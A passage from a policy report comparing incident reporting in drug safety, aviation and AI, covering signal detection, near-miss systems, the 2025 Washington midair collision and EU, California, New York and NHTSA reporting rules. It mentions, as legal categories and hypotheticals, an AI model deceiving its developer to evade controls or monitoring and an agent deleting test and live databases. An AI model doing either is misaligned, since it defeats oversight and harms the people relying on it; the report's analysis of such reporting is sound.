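A larger database tends to produce more alarms whatever it contains, so the researchers ran a control. They replaced the non-serious reports with artificial ones that named each drug and each reaction just as often but paired them at random. Across all drugs, the real non-serious reports had raised the number of alarms by 5.5% and the scrambled ones raised it by 4.4%, so most of the increase came from volume alone. The scrambled reports were much less help in finding known reactions, raising sensitivity only to 10.9%, and they slightly lowered the share of alarms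 that were correct.

Including the minor reports also removed some alarms. In the comparison across all drugs, 5,981 alarms appeared and 1,337 disappeared, 35 of them for anaphylactic shock. The arthritis drug etanercept alone lost 148. The method compares each reaction's share of a drug's reports, so extra reports of mild reactions can lower the share of a serious one. If the drug in the invented example received 400 more reports of headaches, the suspect reaction would fall from 20 of 200 reports to 20 of 600, and the PRR would drop from 10 to 3.3.

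Extra reports about other drugs have the opposite effect, because they dilute the comparison group. This probably explains why troglitazone, a diabetes drug, gained 43 alarms even though it had left the market by about 2000 and patients were unlikely to be sending in new complaints about it. In both cases, a reviewer with the individual records can separate the serious reports again and see which alarms remain.

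The test may underestimate the value of minor reports. The EMA's screening raises alarms only for events it lists as important, so a new pattern of itching or mild dizziness would not have counted as a success. The researchers also did not study whether minor reports helped reviewers decide which alarms were real, or whether they made alarms come sooner. If serious reports of a reaction arrive once a month, the fifth arrives after five months, but an equal number of non-serious reports of the same reaction could halve the wait.

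Reviewers would often have had less information about non-serious cases. In the European figures after the rule change, 28% of non-serious reports lacked the patient's age, compared with 16% of serious ones. On this evidence, collecting every minor case yields a small gain in detection, and the EMA saw no need to change its screening methods because of it. Some countries were already sending most of their non-serious reports before 2017, and Candore and colleagues point out that the EU could have used those countries' data to estimate the effect before making the rule.

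### Duplicates, publicity and masking

Itemized reports can count the same case more than once, a problem that a good summary might avoid. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same reaction. If three patients each appear twice, the database holds six reports, and the pairing of drug and reaction passes the EMA's minimum of five. Published cases are especially prone to duplication, because every company that sells the drug may find and report the same article. Since 2015 the EMA has run a service that enters many of these cases once on behalf of all the companies, and it has entered more than 58,000 so far.

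Publicity changes what people report. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists three recognised patterns:

- in the *notoriety effect*, reports of a side effect increase once people have heard of it;
- in the *spillover effect*, reports on similar drugs increase too;
- in the *Weber effect*, reports rise soon after a drug is launched and then decline.

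Suppose a newspaper story about the drug in the invented example prompts 100 more patients to report the same reaction. The reaction then accounts for 120 of 300 reports, and the PRR rises from 10 to 40. Lawsuits and company programmes that keep in touch with patients can have a similar effect. The EMA leaves legal cases out of its screening. The FDA tells companies to report what they learn from patient programmes only if the reaction is serious, unexpected and reasonably likely to come from the drug.

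*Masking* does the reverse and hides a real signal. It happens when a flood of reports about one drug makes a reaction look normal for all drugs. Suppose another product in the database receives 2,000 reports, of which 1,800 name the suspect reaction:

| | Share of the drug's reports | Share of other drugs' reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the flood** | 20 of 200 (10%) | 200 of 20,000 (1%) | 10 |
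| **After the flood** | 20 of 200 (10%) | 2,000 of 22,000 (9.1%) | 1.1 |

The alarm has disappeared, although all 20 patients are still in the database. A reviewer can restore it by excluding the other product from the comparison. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* mentions a proposal to remove chemotherapy drugs when looking for other drugs that cause vomiting. This requires separate records, or at least separate counts for each pairing of drug and reaction. If the regulator had received only a combined figure for all other drugs, it could not have removed the other product's reports.

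Widely used drugs can account for a large share of a database's reports even without publicity. In the Chinese study, two common antibiotics accounted for 6.2% and 4.4% of all reports. A drug's large share does not always hide a signal. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate made up just over half of the reports in the comparison, so the researchers repeated the analysis against all other reports on children. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal, which suggests that masking did not explain the first result. According to the study, important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported reactions. Regulators are also most likely to overlook these reactions without a statistical alarm.

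These problems are an argument for recording the date and source of each report and for treating an alarm as a reason to read the cases. Collecting only totals would not solve them, because the totals would contain the same duplicates and publicity effects with no way to remove them.

### What periodic reports can reveal

Some side effects are hard to spot in single cases because the same conditions are common without the drug. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 older people have a heart attack each year, and that a drug raises this to 12. If a million older people take the drug, it causes 2,000 extra heart attacks a year. But a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack would have little reason to suspect the drug, so few of these cases would reach the database. Researchers could find the problem by comparing heart attack rates in large groups of people who do and do not take the drug.

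Companies combine this evidence in periodic safety reports. The *Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report*, the international format, covers individual cases, clinical trials, published research and estimates of how many people have used the drug. A side effect that is acceptable in a cancer drug may be a reason to withdraw a sleeping pill, so companies also use the report to weigh the drug's harms against its benefits, which a database of complaints cannot show.

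Periodic totals can also show that a known reaction has become more frequent, even when each new case looks routine because the reaction is already on the label. US companies once had to send the FDA an urgent report when they noticed such an increase, but the agency dropped this requirement in June 1997 as part of a government drive to cut outdated rules. This made the counts in periodic reports more important, although they still need to be compared with the number of people taking the drug.

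Regulators use the two kinds of report together. At the end of 2025, the EMA's committee was still assessing 21 of its 60 signals. It planned to examine eight of them in forthcoming periodic reports. The other 13 went through a separate follow-up procedure, so a signal did not have to wait for a company's next report.

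## Do minor events in aviation warn of serious ones?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Boeing 727-231*, the controller cleared the plane for the approach when it reached 7,000 feet. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, but that minimum height applied only to a later part of the approach. The plane hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

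Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA, the US space agency, they reported it through their airline's new anonymous programme, and United warned its own pilots. Accounts differ on who else was told. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, writes that United had no way to share the warning with TWA. But Linda Connell, who later directed the reporting system that grew out of the crash, told AOPA, an association of private pilots, that United had informed the FAA, the US aviation regulator, which "said it didn't know what to do with the information".

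The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, recommended a national system for reporting incidents, as *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) notes. The FAA opened one in May 1975 but received no reports in six months. Pilots had good reason not to report, since the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. NASA could do neither, so the FAA asked it to run the system, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

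### What NASA does with a report

Anyone involved in aviation can write to ASRS, and about half of the reports come from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

1. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen each report within five working days and give it a broad category.
2. If the report describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation with the power to fix it.
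3. They combine reports of the same event into one record and choose which reports need full analysis.
4. An analyst codes each chosen report and may telephone the reporter to clear up anything unclear.
5. NASA removes identifying details, sends the reporter the strip of the form that carried their name as proof of filing, and destroys the original.
6. After a final check, the account and its codes go into a public database.

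NASA can telephone reporters because ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous, so NASA knows who they are until the analysis ends. But once NASA has destroyed the original report, no later investigator can ask the reporter a new question.

Reporters also get some protection. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if they meet these conditions:

- they broke the rule inadvertently;
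- the case does not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years;
- they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they should have known about it.

The FAA can still formally find that they broke the rule. Wei and Heim point out that few reporting systems both produce safety lessons and hold people accountable, because the threat of a fine deters people from filing the reports that the lessons depend on. An AI company's staff could face the same dilemma.

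An alert can lead to a quick repair. In 2023, after ASRS sent an alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Another alert that year led the FAA to correct a navigation chart that contradicted a controllers' chart. People could confirm these hazards without statistics, by looking at the pavement or comparing the charts.

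According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts by April 2026. That is about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA also credits ASRS with "considerable" input to a 1981 rule that limits distractions in the cockpit, but concedes that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

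When Connell was director, InvestigateWest, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that only 20% of reports were fully processed. About ten part-time experts handled the reports, and Connell said that funding had been flat since 1997. The share may have changed since then. The number of reports rose from about 32,000 a year in the late 1990s to 106,087 in 2023. NASA keeps a broad category for every report, including those that analysts set aside, but this gives much less information than an itemized report.

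This selection makes the public database unreliable for counting events, because a rise in near misses could just mean that analysts chose more of them for full analysis. NASA also warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. The database is more useful for learning how things go wrong, which reporters describe in their own words.

### Flight data that outsiders see only in summary

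Pilots can report only what they notice, but recorders on airliners capture much more, including events that the crew thought were normal. Many airlines send these data to a shared programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), ASIAS has recorder data from more than 32 million flights, radar data from more than 120 million, and hundreds of thousands of written reports. MITRE, a contractor, combines the companies' data after removing identifying details. The programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024.

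ASRS and ASIAS offer outsiders very different views:

| | ASRS | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Main material** | Written accounts that people volunteer | Flight recorder data, radar tracks and written reports |
| **Main gap** | Events that nobody noticed or chose to report | Flights by organisations that do not take part, and the reasons behind what the recorders show |
| **What an outsider can read** | Individual accounts without names | For companies' data, only summaries |

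Even accident investigators have limited access to ASIAS. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only about specific US airline accidents. The programme's board must approve each request and review the material before the NTSB can publish it. Airlines would probably share less if a rival or a lawyer could look up their worst flights, but the secrecy also means that an outsider with only a summary can't check whether the programme has missed something.

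Members also have limited access. They can request combined figures, but one airline waited three to six months for new data to appear. ASIAS does not evaluate individual events.

### Close calls near Washington National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying down the Potomac on a charted path called Route 4, which crossed the jet's approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the shoreline at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and even closer if it flew farther out over the river.

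After the crash, the NTSB gathered the existing records of close encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport:

| Record | Period | Encounters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data, wide definition | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA, ASIAS |
| The same data, narrow definition | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Cockpit alarms telling pilots to take evasive action | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | Airlines (own flights), ASIAS |
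| Pilots' reports to their airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | FAA, ASIAS |
| ASRS reports | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Everyone |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | Army |

The wide definition covers aircraft less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The narrow one lowers those limits to 1,500 feet and 200 feet. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", and *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, notes that the first estimates conflicted with later ones. Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine, because helicopter pilots often agreed to watch for a plane and keep clear of it. The radar data do not show when pilots had agreed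 to do this.

### Why nobody moved the route

The Army had the least information. It did not belong to ASIAS or monitor flight data from its helicopters, and its pilots had filed no near-miss reports in the area. Yet in radar data from the 13 months before the crash, 49% of helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at least once.

PSA did belong to ASIAS, but a jet could have a close call on its final approach without leaving anything in the cockpit alarm data that PSA reviewed. The alarm system does not tell a descending crew to take evasive action below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms there. It can still announce "traffic", but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save those milder warnings for later analysis. PSA had seen no sign of a heightened risk of collision with helicopters.

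The FAA had far more information. An automated tool flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls during the same period. An encounter can be dangerous even when no one breaks a rule, but the NTSB found that the reviewers had concentrated on whether anyone had broken one and had not normally searched the voluntary reports.

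Some FAA staff had understood the danger. In 2013, after a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area, controllers at the airport formed a group to work on helicopter safety and proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled raising the idea again later, but the NTSB found no written proposal or reply. In 2022 the group used the automated tool's reports to identify three danger spots, including the one where the aircraft later collided, and asked the FAA to mark them on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its rules reserved "hotspots" for traffic on the ground.

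The records existed, and some controllers had drawn the right conclusion from them, but nobody with authority over the route moved it. As with surgical staplers, the regulator could have acted on the data it already had. More data might not have helped unless the FAA also made someone responsible for responding to it. The agency was supposed to review its helicopter charts every year, for example, but could not produce any record of these reviews for Washington.

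The reports were also incomplete. One FAA employee who had worked at the tower told investigators that managers often discouraged staff from reporting aircraft that came too close together, because the reports made the tower "look bad". Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. These programmes give more people a way to report, but someone still has to connect the information in separate reports.

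Sharing the information more widely might have helped. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners, and when one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events, define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. The FAA permanently closed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 in March 2025.

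### Heinrich's triangle

A simple count of evasive-action alarms would not have singled out Washington National for the FAA. Between February 2020 and February 2025, planes near the airport had 13.9 of these alarms per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257, so an official who used this list to decide where to investigate would have gone to more than a hundred other airports first.

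The belief that minor events predict major ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for each workplace accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle, and many have assumed that reducing the number of minor accidents will reduce the number of major injuries in proportion.

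In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety consultant Fred Manuele objected that nobody can check the ratio because the original records are unavailable, and that Heinrich described its basis differently in successive editions. Manuele also pointed to US insurance data in which small injury claims had fallen much faster than expensive ones, whereas both would have fallen at the same rate if the ratio were fixed.

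Heinrich's ratio described accidents of the same kind, and adding up different kinds can be very misleading. Suppose a factory has two hazards:

| | Events a year | Chance that an event kills someone | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor cuts** | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| **Forklift near misses** | 50 | 1 in 100 | 0.50 |

If new gloves halve the number of cuts, the total number of events falls by 48%, from 1,050 to 550, but expected deaths fall by only 1%, from 0.51 to 0.505. The safety manager could report a large improvement even though workers' risk of death had barely changed.

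Even for one kind of event, the ratio depends on which cases people count. The 39 months of radar data before the Washington collision include 15,214 encounters under the wide definition and 85 under the narrow one. Another airport could not use either figure to predict how many close encounters it would have before a crash.

### Do airlines with more incidents have more deaths?

In *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large US airlines' rates of non-fatal incidents and accidents in the 1990s with their death risk, the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. The correlation was slightly negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events did not tend to have a higher death risk.

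This doesn't mean that incidents make an airline safer. Fatal crashes are so rare that an airline's record is largely luck. Suppose two airlines each make 500,000 flights a year, and one has a fatal crash every 5 million flights on average and the other every 10 million. Over ten years, the first would average one crash and the second half a crash. If crashes are independent, there is a 53% chance that the safer airline will have at least as many crashes as the other. With only a few airlines to compare, a real link between incidents and deaths could easily go undetected.

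Differences in reporting can also hide a link between minor and serious events. In an extreme case, a table of reported near misses would have made the Army look like the safest operator near Washington, although the NTSB later found that Army helicopters had frequently come close to other aircraft.

Barnett and Wang's result is therefore weak evidence that minor events and disasters are unrelated, but it is a good reason not to rank airlines by their incident counts.

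### When do near misses teach anything?

Airlines might still prevent accidents by learning from near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested this with data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events. The method compares each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences between airlines, such as a stricter reporting culture, don't distort the result.

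In an observational study, airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not become safer after near misses that gave no clear warning of danger. Because the study was observational, something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the improvement. The study also used airlines' later safety records to measure what they had learned, rather than examining what they changed.

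Events in Washington fit this pattern. After a frightening near miss in 2013, controllers formed a group and proposed a new route, but thousands of less dramatic encounters became routine. One Army pilot, who had flown Route 4 about 200 times, told investigators that a conflict with planes landing on runway 33 had "never even crossed his mind". He had met such traffic fewer than ten times, and the tower had always told him to wait.

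If a near miss ends well and looks routine, the people involved may take it as evidence that the system works. This is a problem for any reporting system that relies on people to decide which minor events matter.

### Counts and mechanisms

The evidence that a count of minor events predicts disasters is poor, but there is much better evidence that a particular minor event can reveal how a later disaster will happen. For example, the United crew's escape in 1974 revealed the misunderstanding that killed 92 people six weeks later.

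ASRS accounts from around Washington National also described much of what went wrong in 2025. The NTSB read 13 of them, written between 2010 and 2024:

| Earlier ASRS accounts | The night of the collision |
|---|---|
| A controller could not understand parts of a helicopter's radio message | The helicopter crew did not hear that the jet was circling towards runway 33 |
| One controller was handling both planes and helicopters | One controller was handling both |
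| Helicopters flew above their height limit | The helicopter was above its height limit |
| A helicopter crew said they could see a plane landing on runway 33, then seemed to turn into its path | The helicopter crew said they could see the jet but had probably picked out a different aircraft |

An annual total of near misses would have included all of these events without showing how they were connected. But the accounts did not show that the helicopter's altimeter had probably read about 100 feet too low, which led the crew to think they were within the limit. Investigators worked this out later.

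Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The NTSB knew which airport to search for, but an analyst in 2024 would have seen these accounts among thousands of others about different places and problems. People also remember the United near miss because a crash followed. These two cases can't show how often such accounts come before a disaster. To find that out, researchers would have to collect similar accounts from places where no disaster happened.

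But an account can be useful without predicting a crash. After the near miss in 2013, someone at the FAA could have measured the gap between the helicopter route and the approach to runway 33. A gap of 75 feet was too small, however many helicopters had passed through it safely. AI developers can do similar checks. If an agent deletes a test database because it can't tell test databases from live ones, an engineer can find out whether it would also delete a live one, without first estimating how often that would happen.

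Counts can help decide where to make such checks if they are detailed enough. The airport's overall alarm rate looked unremarkable, but when the FAA mapped close encounters by location after the crash, it found clusters at several places, including the collision site. The FAA has since used similar data to look for conflicts between planes and helicopters at other US airports.

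## What do current rules require AI companies to report about minor failures?

Current rules require AI companies to report very little about minor failures. Most of the rules cover only death, serious injury or something comparable, and a company that sells a chatbot or a coding agent usually doesn't have to report anything less serious. Companies that run driverless cars are the main exception, since they must report many crashes in which nobody is hurt. The FDA's rules on malfunctions also cover AI in medical devices.

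These are the main European and American rules written for AI, as they stand in December 2026:

| Rule | Trigger | Granularity | Deadline | Recipient | Public visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 73** (high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027) | Serious incident | Itemized report | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No routine publication |
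| **EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice** (most capable general-purpose models) | Serious incident | Itemized report with updates | 2 to 15 days for the first report, under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
| **California SB 53, incidents** | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Short itemized report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | Anonymized, aggregated state report each year from 1 January 2027 |
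| **California SB 53, internal use** | Assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's own use of its models | Summary of the assessment | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| **New York RAISE Act** (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Short itemized report | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office |
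| **US Standing General Order, serious crashes** (driverless cars and driver assistance) | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck; for driverless cars, also a tow-away | Itemized report | 5 days | Federal road safety agency | Published monthly with redactions |
| **US Standing General Order, lesser crashes** (driverless cars only) | Property damage over $1,000, or less in some crashes | Itemized report | 15th of the following month | Federal road safety agency | Published monthly with redactions |

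Almost every rule requires itemized reports, so the main limits on what regulators learn are the conditions that trigger a report. The public learns much less, because only the road safety agency publishes records of individual events.

### Europe postpones its broadest duty

Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report serious incidents to the authorities. The requirement applies only to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes tools for recruitment and credit scoring. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

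When the European Commission published its draft guidance and reporting form in September 2025, it expected the Article 73 reporting duty to apply from August 2026. On 27 July 2026, six days before the planned start, amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments postponed the obligations for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws to 2 August 2028. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

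Many older systems will remain exempt even after that, because a system on the market before the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it later. If a company sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged, the tool could malfunction for years without anyone having to report it.

The guidance also appears unfinished. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have published one.

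The amendments did not lower the threshold. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows the same four outcomes as before. Three of them contain the word "serious", but the one on fundamental rights covers any breach of the EU laws that protect those rights. Read literally, this would include a recruitment tool that unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity. A wrong credit score that a clerk corrects the same day would probably not count.

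Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems will still have to collect information about smaller failures through *post-market monitoring*, which means gathering and reviewing experience from a system's use to find problems that need correction. A provider could therefore have detailed records of a thousand minor errors that no authority has seen.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, could ask for some of these files. The amendments put it in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can order these companies to explain their systems and keep any documents it needs to check compliance. It must also publish its decisions on violations and name the company. But an official would first need a reason to ask for the files, as with the FDA's conditions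 for individual reports.

### The Code of Practice

A separate duty already applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 tells them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, in the words quoted by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, fills in the details under its Commitment 9:

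- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* notes that the form's fields follow Commitment 9, which calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The FDA's coded lines on staplers lacked these details.

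Under Commitment 9 of the Code, a company reporting a serious incident should also report any patterns from its monitoring that may be connected to it, which can include individual or aggregate data on near misses. Suppose an agent deletes forty test databases because it cannot tell them from live ones, and then deletes a hospital's live records and seriously harms patients. The company should tell the AI Office about the forty earlier deletions when it reports the hospital incident. Without the hospital incident, Commitment 9 would not require the company to report those deletions, so it does little to warn the AI Office before serious harm occurs.

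The scope of the reporting duty is disputed. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Commission can still question companies when no report is due. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

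EU cybersecurity law also covers some failures. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of digital products have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer could therefore have to report a vulnerability in an AI product before it caused serious harm, but would not have to report an ordinary wrong answer from a chatbot.

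### Four kinds of incident in California

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
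- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

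The theft and loss-of-control categories require death or bodily injury. A catastrophe could qualify by destroying enough property, but only the deception category can cover an event that has done no harm. So if thieves copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet done any harm with them, the company would not have to report a critical safety incident to California. If it had signed the European Code, however, it would have to tell the AI Office within five days.

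Each report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. SB 53 doesn't require the form to include a question about the cause. A company may file a correction if it learns more, but it doesn't have to, so a first account written before the investigation ends could remain the only one on file.

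Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These matter because companies often use new models themselves before the public can. But an assessment estimates what could go wrong, so an accurate summary could leave out every time an internal agent edited the wrong file.

### What Californians will be able to read

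The incident reports and the summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing trade secrets and security. Everyone else must rely on the annual report. *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's calendar of official reports, lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027.

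The annual report will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. Suppose it shows that companies reported three incidents, two involving deception. A reader could not tell whether both deceptions came from the same model, which might suggest a fault in its training, or from two competitors' models, which might suggest a weakness in methods both companies use.

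More detail could compromise anonymity. So few companies train frontier models that the month and type of an incident might identify the company, especially if a newspaper had already written about the incident. The Office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but the public may learn little more than how many incidents were reported.

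That number will not measure minor failures, because companies do not have to submit them. A total of zero could mean that no critical incident occurred, or that companies did not recognise the incidents that did. The FDA's reviewers could at least ask for the file behind a coded line, but in California neither the public nor the state would have such a line to ask about.

### New York's shorter deadline

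Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version aligned some key definitions with California's. The two states define catastrophic risk the same way, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for an incident report as California's law. Members of the public can also report incidents in both states.

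New York and California differ mainly in how quickly companies must report incidents. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes a 72-hour limit, starting when a company determines that a critical safety incident occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. If an engineer finds suspicious logs on 1 March and the company concludes on 10 March that a model had deceived it, New York's deadline is 13 March. California's could be 16 March or 25 March, depending on which date counts as discovery.

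Faster reporting helps in an emergency, but it doesn't cover failures below the reporting threshold. An annual report from New York's new office would have the same gap as California's if it drew only on critical incidents.

### Driverless cars have the lowest threshold

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. The current version of the rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report a crash only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

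Serious crashes are due within five days, whoever was hurt. For lesser crashes, only companies with automated driving systems have to report. They must do so if:

- they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000; or
- the damage is smaller, but their vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object.

The operator of a driverless taxi must file a report if the taxi scrapes a bollard and does $200 of damage, but not if another driver bumps into the taxi at a red light and does $800 of damage. NHTSA drew this distinction to exclude crashes in which a stationary driverless car was hit from behind.

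A company's duty to report a crash starts as soon as it has notice of it. Notice can come from the vehicle's data, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper, and the company cannot wait to verify the claim. This makes it harder to avoid reporting by not investigating, and it gets information to NHTSA while evidence is fresh. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

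Monthly reporting is slower, but much faster than the FDA's quarterly summaries. A company that learns of a lesser crash on 1 June has until 15 July, or 44 days, to report it, whereas a device maker can take up to 119 days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency rejected quarterly reports partly because companies can change these systems overnight with software updates.

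### What the 2025 amendment removed

The previous version of the order required companies to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however slight, and any crash involving driver assistance in which a vehicle was towed away. It gave them one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA extended this deadline to five days because its staff often didn't follow up for several days, and most companies contacted the agency directly after a notable crash.

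The amendment also ended most duplicate reports. Previously, the carmaker, the software developer and the taxi operator might each have filed a report on the same crash, and NHTSA found that the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. This avoids a problem that drug regulators face, but it also means that report counts from 2024 and 2026 are not comparable, because the number of reports could fall while the number of crashes stayed the same.

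In 2026 NHTSA had to renew its permission to collect the reports. Most of the fourteen comments it received supported continuing, and many proposed changes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, left the order unchanged. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment. The current duty expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it, unless the agency issues a new order.

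In the same notice, NHTSA rejected a request to add each fleet's total mileage. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates, but the public data doesn't include it, so readers can't calculate crash rates from that data.

The public may not see the written account of a crash either. Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account. NHTSA does not have to agree, but it leaves information that companies claim is confidential out of the monthly data. NHTSA still has the itemized report, but the public version is closer to a row of coded fields. It may show that a car hit a fixed object at low speed, but not that its software had misclassified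 a chain across a driveway as a shadow.

### Failures below every threshold

Each of these failures would normally escape all the rules in the table:

| Failure | Why no report is due |
|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund rule | The chatbot is not a high-risk system, and nobody suffers serious harm |
| A coding agent deletes a test database | The loss is too small to be a serious or critical incident |
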